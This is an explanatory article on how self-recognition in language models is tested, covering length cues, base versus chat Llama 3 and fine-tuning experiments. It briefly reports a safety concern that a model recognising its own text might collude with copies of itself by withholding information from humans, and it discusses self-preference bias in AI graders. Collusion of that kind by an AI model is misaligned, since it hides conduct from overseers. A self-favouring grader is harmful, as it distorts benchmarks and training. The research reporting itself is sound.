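# What counts as self-recognition in a language model: detecting a style versus knowing that the style is one's own

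## What a self-recognition test asks, and what a pass requires

In research on language models, self-recognition is a model's ability to identify text it generated as its own. In a typical test, a person and a model each summarise the same news article in three or four short sentences. A researcher then shows the same model both summaries, labelled 1 and 2, and asks which one it wrote. A single correct answer could be luck, so the researcher repeats the test with hundreds or thousands of articles and counts how often the model picks its own summary.

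The test takes place in a new conversation, so the model has no memory of writing the summary and has only the wording to go on. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a collection of tests of cognitive capabilities in language models, calls this "amnesic authorship attribution". Someone who finds an unsigned typescript in a drawer and can't recall whether they wrote it is in much the same position.

So a right answer has to come from something in the text, or from how the text relates to the article, and researchers disagree about which cues count. A model might know how it writes, or it might just pick the longer summary or the one that sounds less like a journalist. The results also conflict. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) briefly surveys them. One set of experiments found that models had some ability to pick out their own outputs. Laine and colleagues got mixed results,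 with some models clearly above chance. Davidson and colleagues found no consistent self-recognition, because the models they tested chose whichever answer seemed best. How much these results conflict depends partly on what counts as a pass.

### Two kinds of model, two kinds of question

A *base model* is trained only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. *Post-training* further trains the base model into an assistant, called a *chat model*. Meta published both versions of Llama 3 8B, a small model with eight billion parameters, so a researcher can ask both the same question and see what post-training changed.

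The question about the two summaries is an example of *paired presentation*, in which the model sees two texts and picks its own. A model that guesses is right half the time on average, so *chance level* is 50%. Over 1,000 independent guesses, the score falls between about 47% and 53% nineteen times out of twenty, so a score in that range could easily come from guessing.

Language models also tend to favour an option because of its position, for instance by answering "1" more often than "2" whatever the texts contain. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, deal with these *order effects* by showing the model every pair twice, once with its own text first and once with its own text second, and counting correct choices over both rounds. A model that always answers "1" then scores exactly 50%. However, this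 count can miss a weak ability to recognise its own text when the model also has a strong habit of answering "1". Suppose the model puts a 90% probability on its own text when that text comes first, and 30% when it comes second. The count gives it one right and one wrong, although the average probability it puts on its own text is 60%.

In *individual presentation*, the model sees one text, with no other to compare it to, and must answer yes or no to whether it wrote it. Ackerman and Panickssery regard this as harder than comparing two texts side by side, but also as free of some of the confounds. The results can still be distorted by *response bias*, the tendency to give the same answer regardless of who wrote the text. If a tenth of the texts are the model's own, a model that always answers "no" is right 90% of the time without recognising anything. *Balanced accuracy*, a standard remedy,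 averages the accuracy on the model's own texts (here 0%) and the accuracy on everyone else's (here 100%), which gives this model 50%.

Ackerman and Panickssery use a different remedy. They record the probability of "yes" after the model's own text and after the other author's text, and count the comparison as correct if the first probability is higher. A general lean towards "no" has little effect on the result, since it lowers both probabilities. But a comparison can count as correct even when the model would answer "no" to both texts, for example if it gives "yes" a 4% probability for its own summary and 1% for the human's. An accuracy of 60% on this measure therefore means that "yes" was more probable for the model's own text in 60% of the comparisons, not that the model answered "yes" to 60% of its own texts.

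### What a model could go on

Any feature of a text that a model may use to judge authorship is a *cue*. Length and tone are cues that a human reader could use too. *Perplexity* is different, because it measures how unexpected a text is to one particular model. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | the tokens before it) ),

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Since a model writes by picking tokens that it rates as probable, its own text usually comes out low.

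Text that a model didn't write can also have low perplexity for that model, so low perplexity alone doesn't mark text as its own. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) gave the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B, a larger model in the same family, text that it had memorised, such as Shakespeare and the Declaration of Independence. The model's uncertainty about each next token, a measure closely related to perplexity, was very low on these passages. Yet the model put a probability near zero on having written them, against 0.85 to 0.88 for its own one-sentence summaries. Low surprise evidently doesn't produce a claim of authorship by itself, so even a cue this closely tied to the individual model has to be interpreted.

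*Activations* are the numbers a model computes internally as it reads or writes each token. Researchers look at them because an answer can leave out something the model has computed. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) reports that when a model is shown one text at a time, its activations distinguish its own text from other text, but its yes-or-no answers do not reflect the difference.

### Knowing one's own style, and telling styles apart

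A model could score above 50% in either format for quite different reasons, and Ackerman and Panickssery try to separate two of them. They reserve "true" self-recognition for cases that entail knowledge of one's own writing style. They contrast it with "discriminability", which covers detecting consistent style differences between two sets of texts and judging texts as more or less "human-like", by which they mean similar to the text a model learns to predict in its first stage of training.

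Human-likeness matters because in many of these tests the competing text comes from a person. A chat model that has learned that it is an AI, and that can tell AI prose from a newspaper's, could score very well by picking the AI-sounding summary every time, even if it couldn't tell its own prose from another assistant's. This method would stop working if the human's summary were replaced with one by a rival chat model.

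Ackerman and Panickssery care about the difference because of AI safety. A model that recognizes its own writing might collude with other instances of itself, holding back certain information until it could tell that it was talking to itself and not to a human. They also think self-recognition could be a basis for resisting malicious prompts. Both uses require the model to treat one of the texts as its own, as well as notice that two texts differ.

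Calling a text a model's "own" can mean that the model produced it or that it is in the model's style. In one prompt, Ackerman and Panickssery tell the model to answer "yes" if the text seems like "something you might have written". This asks about resemblance, and a text can resemble a model's output without being one. For example, the model that G. tested identified a base model's summaries as its own about as confidently as it did the summaries it had written. G. therefore describes the ability as recognition of the Assistant, the character that post-training mainly shapes, and holds that this character is the "self" to the extent that the model has one. On that view, a model that identifies a base model's summary as its own is wrong about who produced the text, but perhaps not about whose style it is in.

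### The two-part requirement

A pass counts as self-recognition only if the model detects a feature that differs between its own text and other text, and correctly takes that feature as a sign of its own authorship.

A model that can only detect a style can sort texts into two groups but can't identify which group is its own. A model might also be able to describe its own habits accurately but fail to recognize them in a given text.

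The two-part requirement generalizes Ackerman and Panickssery's explanation of one odd result, and goes somewhat further than they did. The base version of Llama 3 8B treated greater length as a sign that a text was someone else's, while the chat version correctly treated it as a sign that the text was its own. Ackerman and Panickssery suggest that the base model had picked up on the difference and was "simply guessing what it meant, and happening to guess wrong". This explanation only works if detecting a difference and interpreting it are separate steps.

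Later work makes roughly the same distinction. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) separates a *self-index*, which marks material as one's own, from *self-reference*, the ability to recognise that material. The match isn't exact, because a self-index already marks ownership, whereas detection alone requires only a difference between two texts. *AwarenessBench* defines self-recognition as associating one's own outputs with oneself, and tests identity in a separate sub-task. The model first sees two continuations of the same 128-character opening, one written by a person and one by itself, labelled "Entity 1" and "Entity 2". It then has to say which entity it is.

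### What a score can and cannot reveal

A toy calculation, which comes from none of these papers and simplifies a good deal, helps with reading the scores. Suppose the model relies on a single cue. Let *d* be the chance that the cue, read correctly, points to the model's own text, and let *a* be the chance that the model reads it correctly. There are two ways to get a pair right. Either the cue is truthful and the model reads it correctly, or the cue is misleading and the model misreads it, so that the errors cancel. If the two chances are independent,

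accuracy = da + (1 − d)(1 − a).

Suppose the cue is length, and the model's summary is the longer one in 80 of 100 pairs, so d = 0.8. A model that always picks the longer text as its own (a = 1) gets 80% right. A model that in effect guesses at random each time whether its own text is the longer or the shorter one (a = 0.5) gets 50%. A model that always picks the shorter text (a = 0) gets 20%.

The same formula, rearranged, reads 2 × accuracy − 1 = (2d − 1)(2a − 1). Each bracket measures how far one half of the requirement stands from a coin toss, and the score depends on their product. Some values:

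| | a = 1 | a = 0.75 | a = 0.5 | a = 0.25 | a = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0.5 (useless cue) | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| d = 0.65 | 65% | 57.5% | 50% | 42.5% | 35% |
| d = 0.8 | 80% | 65% | 50% | 35% | 20% |
| d = 0.95 | 95% | 72.5% | 50% | 27.5% | 5% |

The top row and the middle column are all 50%, so a score at chance has two possible explanations. The model may have found no useful difference between the texts, or it may have found a very reliable one without knowing which text it marks as the model's own. A score of 50% alone therefore doesn't show that the model can't tell the texts apart.

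A score well below chance, such as 20%, is more informative than a score at chance, because guessing is unlikely to produce it. To be wrong that reliably, a model must have detected a real difference between the texts but misidentified which one was its own.

Ackerman and Panickssery report a mild case of this. They gave the chat version of Llama 3 8B single-sentence news summaries of 20 to 30 words, one at a time, without the article or the writing instructions. Its accuracy against human-written sentences was 40.6%, and luck alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a hundred tries. On the toy model, a score of 40.6% requires d to be at least 59.4%, so something in those sentences did separate the two authors, and the model held it to be a sign of the wrong one. With the article and the instructions in the prompt, accuracy on the same collection was 61.0%. Ackerman and Panickssery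 take this to suggest that the model used the context to override its surface-level judgement. It could also be that the article supplied a different cue altogether, namely which facts a summary picks out. (This was the only one of five collections where the model fell below chance, so the result shouldn't carry too much weight.)

In the toy model, a score above chance does require both halves, since neither d nor a can be lower than the score. But different combinations of d and a can produce the same score, as the two 65% results in the table show. Independence is also a strong assumption. If the language model reads the cue correctly mostly on pairs where the cue is truthful, perhaps because it has a second cue to help it, then d = 0.8 and a = 0.5 can give a score as high as 70%.

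The bigger worry is that a high value of *a* may not come from self-knowledge. A model that doesn't know what length indicates about authorship may still interpret it the same way for every pair, which makes *a* either 1 or 0 by luck. On a test with a single strong cue, a lucky guess of this sort gives the same result as knowledge. So does the inference "I am an AI, and this one sounds like an AI". Both put the right label on the right text without relying on any acquaintance with the model's own writing, which Ackerman and Panickssery require for "true" self-recognition. A single accuracy figure can't distinguish these cases. A researcher would have to vary the cues and the competing authors, or compare models that differ in what they could have learned about themselves.

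### When right answers may be enough

Some definitions of self-recognition require less. *Know Thyself?* (2025) describes it as the task of recognising one's own outputs and leaves open how a model does this. That definition is sensible for some purposes.

The best example is *self-preference*, a model's bias toward scoring its own outputs above others that human annotators rate as equally good. Developers use language models to grade other models in benchmarks and to supply the reward signal in training, so this bias can distort both. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng) treats self-recognition as telling one's own outputs from those of others, and finds that its strength rises linearly with the strength of self-preference. Someone who runs a benchmark can use that relationship to predict whether a grader will favour its own answers. As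 long as the relationship holds, the prediction works whether the grader knows that the style is its own or merely claims the longer text as its own.

This is a good argument, and the two-part requirement doesn't refute it, because the requirement concerns what a model knows about itself, while the person with the benchmark wants one score that predicts another. But the second half of the requirement, knowing that the style is one's own, still matters somewhat here. According to a summary of *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, swapping the labels that name each text's source made some models, on some datasets, favour the text labelled as their own over the one they had actually written. If that carries over to unlabelled texts, a grader that identifies its own text with 20% accuracy would tend to favour its rivals' texts, and one with 80% accuracy would tend to favour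 its own, although both are equally good at telling the texts apart.

A grader's score on a self-recognition test may not predict its accuracy after retraining. A grader that gets answers right by claiming the longer text as its own will get them wrong once a developer trains it to be brief and its rivals write longer texts. The score alone doesn't show whether this will happen, so anyone who has to rely on the grader after the next update would benefit from knowing which cue it used and why it took that cue as a sign of its own writing.

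## The first tests: models picking out their own summaries and continuations

The link between self-recognition and self-preference comes from a 2024 study by Arjun Panickssery and colleagues. (Nina Panickssery co-wrote the work on Llama 3.) They tested whether three chat models could identify their own writing. The models were Llama 2 7B, a small model from the generation before Llama 3, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Newer models have replaced all three, so the scores are out of date, but researchers still use the design. The training experiments also raise a question that work on newer models hasn't settled, which is whether a model recognises its own style if someone had to tell it which style that was.

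### Three models and 2,000 news articles

Panickssery and colleagues took 1,000 articles each from XSUM, which pairs BBC stories with one-sentence human summaries, and CNN/DailyMail, which pairs news stories with three or four short highlights. Each model summarised every article in its collection's format. To remove easy giveaways, the researchers then deleted openings such as "Here are some highlights", stripped out bullet points, and matched the punctuation and initial capitals to the human summaries.

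In the paired question, a user claims to have mixed up some summaries and asks the model which of two it wrote. The score is the probability the model assigns to its own summary, averaged over both orders of presentation, so 0.5 is chance.

GPT-4 scored 0.672 on XSUM and 0.747 on CNN/DailyMail, and Panickssery and colleagues put its overall accuracy at 73.5%. The other two models were close to chance, with GPT-3.5 scoring 0.535 and 0.481 and Llama 2 scoring 0.514 and 0.505. All three were best at telling their own summaries from human ones. Llama 2 could do this but failed completely against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and GPT-3.5 did poorly against GPT-4. GPT-4 did no better against Llama 2 than against GPT-3.5, although the researchers had expected a less similar model's summaries to be easier to distinguish.

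Much of the weak performance came from models answering by position. Llama 2 gave the same label in both orders for 83% of the XSUM pairs and nearly every CNN/DailyMail pair. GPT-3.5 did so for about 60% of pairs in both collections. On CNN/DailyMail, it chose the other summary in both orders for 23% of pairs and its own for 15%, so it may have detected a real difference but attributed it to the wrong author. GPT-4 answered by position on 38% of the CNN/DailyMail pairs, but it chose its own summary in both orders for 60% and the other summary for only 2%.

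For the individual question, the researchers divided the model's probability of "yes" for its own summary by the sum of its probabilities of "yes" for its own summary and the rival's. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 4% for its own summary and 2% for the rival's scores 0.67. The table shows the average scores, with XSUM first and CNN/DailyMail second. Anthropic's Claude 2 appears only as a rival.

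| Model asked | Rival: GPT-4 | Rival: GPT-3.5 | Rival: Llama 2 | Rival: Claude 2 | Rival: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | – | 0.526 / 0.602 | 0.638 / 0.619 | 0.561 / 0.634 | 0.710 / 0.715 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.500 / 0.493 | – | 0.514 / 0.502 | 0.505 / 0.498 | 0.581 / 0.518 |
| Llama 2 | 0.495 / 0.501 | 0.498 / 0.495 | – | 0.495 / 0.503 | 0.502 / 0.495 |

Only GPT-4 distinguished between sources to any useful degree, and it was strongly biased towards answering "no". Its average confidence that it had written a text was below 0.2 for every source, including itself. Llama 2 had the opposite bias, with an average confidence between 0.71 and 0.73 for every source.

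In the paired test, Llama 2 performed about as expected for a model that can sometimes tell machine prose from journalism but can't tell one model's prose from another's. GPT-4 also beat chance against other chat models, so it must have used a cue that distinguished its summaries from theirs, but that cue may not have been style. Human annotators preferred GPT-4's summaries to GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and to Llama 2's 63% of the time, so GPT-4 could have done somewhat better than chance by claiming the better summary. Later studies tried to separate recognizing style from judging quality.

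The ranking of the models isn't stable either. Panickssery and colleagues cite a 2023 test with pairs of ten-sentence fables in which GPT-4 scored below 50% and GPT-3.5 did better.

### Training a model to pick its own summaries

Panickssery and colleagues suspected that models prefer their own text because they recognise it. To test this, they changed how well the models recognised their text and measured whether preference changed too. They *fine-tuned* GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, training them further on a small set of examples. Each example showed an article, the model's own summary and a rival's, followed by the correct label, "1" or "2". Training made the model more likely to produce that label. The rivals were the other two chat models and the human writer. The largest runs used 500 examples from one collection, and smaller runs used 2 or 10. The researchers then tested each model on articles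 they had held back and on the other collection.

The control runs kept the format and changed the question. The researchers trained the models to say which summary was longer, which had more vowels or which was more readable, and also to answer "1" every time or to answer at random. After each run they measured recognition and preference. The preference question shows the same two summaries and asks which one the model prefers. These are the main results for GPT-3.5, with recognition first and preference second:

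| What GPT-3.5 learned | Tested on XSUM | Tested on CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no fine-tuning) | 0.535 / 0.582 | 0.481 / 0.431 |
| Its own text, 2 XSUM examples | 0.631 / 0.618 | 0.453 / 0.376 |
| Its own text, 10 XSUM examples | 0.674 / 0.657 | 0.489 / 0.421 |
| Its own text, 500 XSUM examples | 0.896 / 0.898 | 0.738 / 0.750 |
| Its own text, 2 CNN/DailyMail examples | 0.620 / 0.587 | 0.497 / 0.423 |
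| Its own text, 10 CNN/DailyMail examples | 0.649 / 0.627 | 0.587 / 0.487 |
| Its own text, 500 CNN/DailyMail examples | 0.764 / 0.787 | 0.959 / 0.970 |
| The longer text, on CNN/DailyMail | 0.574 / 0.572 | 0.169 / 0.188 |
| The text with more vowels, on CNN/DailyMail | 0.608 / 0.586 | 0.176 / 0.171 |
| The more readable text, on CNN/DailyMail | 0.450 / 0.416 | 0.617 / 0.629 |

After training on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 was nearly perfect on the dataset those examples came from, and more than half of the gain carried over to the other dataset. In the paper's tables, Llama 2 scored only 0.454 on XSUM and 0.592 on CNN/DailyMail after 500 examples, each time on the dataset it had trained on, although Panickssery and colleagues claim over 90% accuracy for it as well. Some of the Llama 2 figures also can't be right. One run taught it to answer "1" every time, which should score about 0.5, but its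 reported score is 0.949. It seems safest to rely on the GPT-3.5 results.

For the two-part requirement, the length control is more informative than the main result. After GPT-3.5 had been trained to pick the longer CNN/DailyMail summary, it scored only 0.169 when asked which summary it had written. For 75% of the pairs, it chose the rival's summary whichever order the two were shown in. Presumably it was still picking the longer summary, and its own was usually shorter. If so, picking the shorter one would have scored about 0.83. Before any training, GPT-3.5 scored 0.481 on this dataset, so it either missed a strong cue in the length or didn't know that the shorter summary was usually its own.

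Across these runs, recognition and preference rose and fell together in a nearly linear relationship. The control runs lie on the same line, and Panickssery and colleagues conclude that the link isn't a side effect of fine-tuning. They also checked whether training had made the models write better summaries, which would have justified the preference, but the evaluators slightly preferred the summaries from before the training.

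The straight line may partly reflect a habit of answering by one cue. Both questions show the same two summaries and require the answer "1" or "2", so a model that has learned to use a cue for one question may use it for any similar question. The length-trained model fits this explanation, since its preference score fell to 0.188 along with its recognition score. But the habit can't fully explain the line, because preference also rose when the summaries weren't shown in pairs. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate XSUM summaries one at a time, from one to five, and converted the ratings to the same 0-to-1 scale. On this measure, training on 500 XSUM authorship examples raised its preference for its own summaries over human ones from 0.528 to 0.753, while training on length with the same collection left it at 0.517.

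Researchers still dispute whether recognition causes preference. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeats the experiments of four well-known papers on self-preference and attributes about 90% of the measured effect to the judges' uncertainty, which leaves a much smaller bias to explain. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) describes a rival explanation from Wataoka and colleagues, who propose that judges favour text with low perplexity.

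### Whether taught assignment counts

After training on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 appears to meet both parts of the requirement, because it can tell the texts apart and identify its own. But those examples were labeled with the correct answers. GPT-3.5 may already have been able to detect the differences, in which case the training taught it only which style to call its own.

The small runs seem to support this, because two examples can hardly teach a model a new way of reading style. These runs raised the XSUM score from 0.535 to between 0.62 and 0.63, whichever collection the examples came from. However, training GPT-3.5 to compare vowel counts raised the same score to about 0.60, even though that training contained no information about authorship. Both kinds of training also made the model's answers depend less on position, which could account for some of the gain. So it's plausible that the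 model had already detected the features, but these runs don't establish it.

There is a reasonable case for counting it as self-recognition when a model has been taught to identify texts as its own. People learn some things about themselves this way. Many don't recognise their own voice the first time they hear a recording, but they do from then on once someone tells them whose it is. Any self-knowledge that chat models have also comes from some kind of training. Ackerman and Panickssery think the chat version of Llama 3 8B learned its style from experience with its own outputs during post-training. If that counts, GPT-3.5 can't be ruled out just because its ability came from training.

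Panickssery and colleagues use the word "self" in what they call a prosaic sense, without claiming that a model has any notion of itself. In the first version of the paper, they also defend simple cues. If a model recognises itself by its verbosity, they argue, then a high self-recognition score after training on verbosity doesn't make verbosity a confounder. This is right about detecting a style, but it doesn't settle whether the model knows the style is its own, as the results for the length-trained GPT-3.5 show.

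The case against treating this trained ability as self-knowledge is that the same training easily teaches a model to claim another model's text. St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, fine-tuned three newer models to claim their own text, using only 100 samples per collection. The ability generally carried over to question formats and subjects that the training hadn't included, though less well to code. They then trained GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, to claim the text of Alibaba's Qwen 3.0 30B, and trained Qwen to claim the text of a larger GPT-OSS model. These false claims carried over to other formats too. So transfer to new tests doesn't show whether a model has learned something about itself or has learned to call another model's style its own.

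The models' preferences also followed their false claims. St. Amand and colleagues had the retrained models rank several models' answers to 805 instructions. GPT-OSS moved Qwen's answers up by 1.14 places on average, and Qwen moved the larger GPT-OSS model's up by 0.33. St. Amand and colleagues argue that if the training had only made the models better at detecting style, it shouldn't have shifted their preferences like this. The habit explanation applies here too, since a model that has learned to pick Qwen's style may pick it whatever question it is asked.

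These results suggest that when a model is taught through labels which style is its own, what it learns isn't tied to how it writes. It would have learned whichever style the labels assigned to it, whereas a model that learned its style from its own writing would have learned a different one if it had written differently. The labels in the GPT-3.5 experiments were correct because the researchers made them so.

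On balance, a model taught to assign a style correctly meets the two-part requirement, which is to detect the style and assign it correctly, regardless of how the model learned to do so. A model taught a false assignment fails, even if that assignment generalises well. Passing after fine-tuning is evidence only about the fine-tuned model and can't show that the model knew its own style beforehand. The distinction may be less clear in practice, since St. Amand and colleagues think models might pick up the ability incidentally when developers train them on related tasks.

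Training on correct authorship labels may also affect a model's behavior outside the test. Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, reused the summary task on GPT-4.1 and two open models to study *emergent misalignment*, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, starts to behave badly in general. Training on correct labels before the harmful fine-tuning usually reduced the misalignment, while training on the same kind of pairs with random labels made it worse in the two open models.

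Only the labels differed, which suggests that how they were assigned matters. But Tagade and colleagues compared correct labels with random ones, not with consistently false ones, so the benefit might come from learning any stable answer. They take no position on whether the task involves genuine self-knowledge and describe the literature as divided on the question.

### Continuing someone else's text

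Laine and colleagues used a different task in the same year. Their Situational Awareness Dataset tests a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, including its ability to recognize its own writing. The model is given the opening of a human text, from sources such as Reddit and the EU AI Act, and writes a plausible continuation. It then has to distinguish its own continuation from the original.

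Ackerman and Panickssery describe the continuation task as more challenging than the summary task. One likely reason is that the model has to imitate another writer, such as a Reddit poster, so the text shows less of the assistant's usual style. Several larger models passed, but Llama 2 7B chat didn't, although it had distinguished its own summaries from human ones.

The result also depended on the prompt, and Laine and colleagues looked closely at which prompts led to success. Panickssery and colleagues, by contrast, report that wording made little difference to their scores in preliminary experiments. Rewording the question doesn't change the two texts, so if the score rises, the new wording must have changed which features the model used or which author it assigned them to. A prompt could even supply that assignment, much as labels do in training, for instance by stating that the model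 is an AI when the other author is a person.

Panickssery and colleagues studied how recognition affects grading, and Laine and colleagues studied which models and prompts produce it. Neither study aimed to identify the cues the models used. In the continuation test, the other text always came from a person, so a model could have passed just by picking the text that sounded like an AI. Ackerman and Panickssery gave both tasks to Llama 3 8B to find out which cues it used.

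## Text length as a cue: two versions of Llama 3 read it in opposite ways

Ackerman and Panickssery chose Llama 3 8B because it was small, openly available and from a family of models that had already passed tests of this kind. They first reported results in July 2024 and published the finished study in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The chat version picked out its own writing better than they had expected. When they looked for the reason, they noticed that its texts were usually longer than the human-written ones.

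### Longer in three datasets, shorter in one

The study used 1,000 news articles each from CNN/DailyMail and XSUM, 1,000 texts from SAD (the continuation task from the Situational Awareness Dataset), and 1,188 examples from DOLLY. The DOLLY examples are requests to summarise a Wikipedia article or extract information from it, along with people's answers. The model wrote its texts under instructions as close as possible to the ones the human writers had followed. For the test, the researchers gave it the source text, the instructions and the two candidate texts. Every pair appeared in both orders, which makes 2,000 choices for each comparison (2,376 for DOLLY).

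The chat model beat chance against the human writers in all four datasets. This is how the lengths compared:

| Dataset | Median length ratio, model to human | Pairs in which the model's text was longer | Correlation between length and choice (confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 1.5 | 98% | 0.10 (0.08 to 0.12) |
| XSUM | 1.5 | 96% | 0.21 (0.17 to 0.24) |
| SAD | 1.4 | 83% | 0.03 (0.00 to 0.06) |
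| DOLLY | 0.71 | 32% | 0.41 (0.35 to 0.46) |

(The paper's caption describes the percentages as pairs in which the model's text was *shorter*, but the ratios only make sense the other way round. The DOLLY rows also have no names. The first is presumably the human, as in the other datasets.)

The last column gives the correlation, across pairs, between how much longer the model's text was than the human's and how much more probability the model put on its own text. A positive correlation means the model was more inclined to claim its text when that text was relatively long. The correlation is positive for three of the datasets and indistinguishable from zero for SAD.

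On the news summaries, the small correlations probably understate how much length mattered. A model that always picked the longer text with the same confidence would be right on 98% of the CNN/DailyMail pairs, but the correlation could still be close to zero because its confidence wouldn't rise with the difference in length. The effect is clearer on DOLLY, perhaps because the model's text there was sometimes longer and sometimes shorter.

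A model that always picked the longer text as its own would score these same percentages, 98%, 96% and 83% on the first three datasets and 32% on DOLLY. The chat model still beat chance on DOLLY, so it must have used other cues there that outweighed length.

### Cutting the texts to the same length

A correlation can't establish that the model used length, since longer summaries also tend to contain more facts and adjectives. Ackerman and Panickssery therefore repeated the test with texts of equal length. They tried both keeping only texts that were already equally long and cutting every text to a set number of characters. The two methods gave similar results, and they used the second because it left them with more texts.

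They deliberately cut every text. If a researcher shortens only the longer text in a pair, it breaks off mid-sentence while the other ends with a full stop, and the broken ending then marks the text that used to be longer. Research on detecting AI-written text sometimes runs this risk. *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (2026), for example, cuts only the longer text in each pair of human and machine texts, to match the length of the shorter one.

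Another option is to restrict the length of the answers when the model writes them, as *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (2024) does. This keeps the texts intact, but models don't always comply. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) reports that Google's Gemma model, when asked for replies of 400–600 or 600–1,000 words, never met the limit on the instructions tested.

With the lengths equal, the chat model still told its own texts from human ones in all four datasets. Its success rate after these controls was about 66% to 73%, depending on the dataset, on a measure that averages the model's probabilities over both orders. Accuracy mostly fell compared with the uncut texts, but on DOLLY it rose. Ackerman and Panickssery's explanation is that human answers were longer there, so length had been misleading the model. (Against other AI models, cutting the texts removed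 most or all of its success.)

The rise in accuracy on DOLLY is better evidence of a length cue than the falls elsewhere. Cutting a text also removes information, so accuracy might have fallen simply because the model had less to read. That can't easily explain a rise. A rise makes sense if the model had been treating longer text as its own and could no longer do so after the cut.

The chat model used length but didn't depend on it. The researchers had found and removed a *confound*, a difference between the texts that lets a model pass without the ability the test is meant to measure. At this point in the paper, they present length as an example of how surface differences can let a model succeed using something other than self-knowledge.

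### The base model's misreading

They then gave the same task to the base version of Llama 3 8B, using texts it had written. They reasoned that if the chat model knows its own style, it must have learned this in post-training, so the base model should fail. The base model did fail when the texts were of equal length.

The base model did even worse on the uncut CNN/DailyMail and XSUM texts. This is odd, because it could have used length as an extra cue. Its summaries, like the chat model's, were longer than the human ones. I roughly estimate from the paper's length ratios that they were about 1.8 times the human length on CNN/DailyMail and 1.25 times on XSUM. Ackerman and Panickssery found that the base model was using length, at least in part, but was treating the longer text as the other author's.

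They conclude that the chat model's use of length "might not have been a confound at all" and may instead have reflected true knowledge of the kind of text it produces. In their discussion they go a little further and treat length as proof that a model can learn at least one style feature in post-training and then use it to recognise itself.

Both versions could detect which text was longer. If that were enough to pass, the base model would have passed too, or at least done better with the cue than without it. It did worse, so a model can detect the difference in length without knowing whether its own text is the longer or the shorter one. The chat model did have that information, most likely from its post-training.

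This result is important for the two-part requirement, but the researchers mention it only in a parenthesis in the results and a sentence in the discussion. They don't say how strongly the base model relied on length. The result also comes from only one pair of models and two collections of news summaries.

### Does reading length correctly take self-knowledge?

There is a good case that length is part of a model's style. The chat model and the human writers followed nearly the same instructions, but the model wrote about 50% more on the news articles. Gemma also failed to write at the requested length, and *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* describes models as having a prior over response lengths, meaning a tendency toward certain lengths that a plain request often can't change. Someone who knows they are long-winded knows something true about how they write, and it seems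 arbitrary not to call that self-knowledge if knowing that they like semicolons counts.

Researchers who build AI-text detectors rule out length as a cue. *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* treats differences in length as a source of trivial shortcuts. This makes sense because a detector has to work on texts of any length from any source. If all the human texts in a benchmark happen to be short, a detector that learns to flag long ones will be useless outside that benchmark. But a self-recognition test measures what a model knows about its own writing, which can include how long its texts tend to be, even if length is a trivial cue for telling people from machines.

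The weak point is the step from the chat model reading length correctly to it knowing how long its texts are, not the simplicity of length as a cue. At least two other explanations fit the same result.

One possible explanation is that the chat model guessed what length meant and happened to be right, just as the base model may have guessed and been wrong. A model that applies the same reading to every pair has made only one guess, and with two possible readings that guess has about an even chance of being correct. The chat model's correct reading is therefore some evidence that it knows its own length, but not much. Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that the model knows and that it is guessing. Knowledge would produce the correct reading every time and a guess would produce it half the time, so the result should move them to odds of two to one in favour of knowledge.

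The other explanation is a general belief that AI text is long, which a chat model could combine with the knowledge that it is an AI. This also accounts for the base model's failure, because a model trained only to predict text has less reason to count itself among the assistants. Models do seem to rely on general beliefs of this sort. *Know Thyself?* reports that models appear to assume that GPT and Claude are the top systems, and often associate high-quality text with them. (A model might also claim the longer text because it looks better, which is a separate problem.)

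The contrast with the base model suggests that noticing the difference in length isn't enough to know what it means. But it can't show whether the post-trained model is using knowledge of itself or of AI assistants in general, because post-training could have supplied either.

### When a cue counts

These explanations differ on what would have happened if the model had written differently. Suppose Meta had trained the chat version of Llama 3 8B to be brief. If the original model knew how long its texts were, the brief version should take the shorter text as its own. If the original was relying on a belief about AI text, the brief version would probably still claim the longer one. If the original was guessing, there is no particular reason for the guess to change with the outputs.

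This suggests that a cue counts towards self-recognition only if the model would interpret it differently if its own outputs changed in that respect. Otherwise, the model could be right about its current outputs by coincidence.

The condition doesn't require the model to adjust immediately. People's ideas about themselves lag behind their habits, and someone who has recently learned to write concisely may still think of themselves as verbose for a while. The model's reading must come from its own outputs, directly or indirectly. GPT-3.5's came indirectly, through a teacher that supplied correct labels, although nothing would have updated that reading if the model's style had later changed. A model trained to claim another model's text doesn't meet the condition.

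Some of the existing data bear on this already, because the chat model's text wasn't always the longer one. On DOLLY it was usually shorter than the human's. The model had the article and the instructions in front of it, so it could in principle have worked out that it would write a short answer to this kind of request. It seems to have gone on claiming the longer text anyway. The comparisons with other AI models offer a further check. Each cell gives the median length ratio, the share of pairs in which the chat model's text was longer, and the correlation between length and choice:

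| Other author | CNN/DailyMail | XSUM |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.6 / 98% / 0.15 | 1.1 / 75% / 0.23 |
| Claude 2 | 1.2 / 79% / 0.16 | 1.0 / 55% / 0.31 |
| GPT-4 | 0.96 / 42% / 0.04 | 1.1 / 76% / 0.22 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.0 / 55% / 0.13 | 1.2 / 78% / 0.31 |
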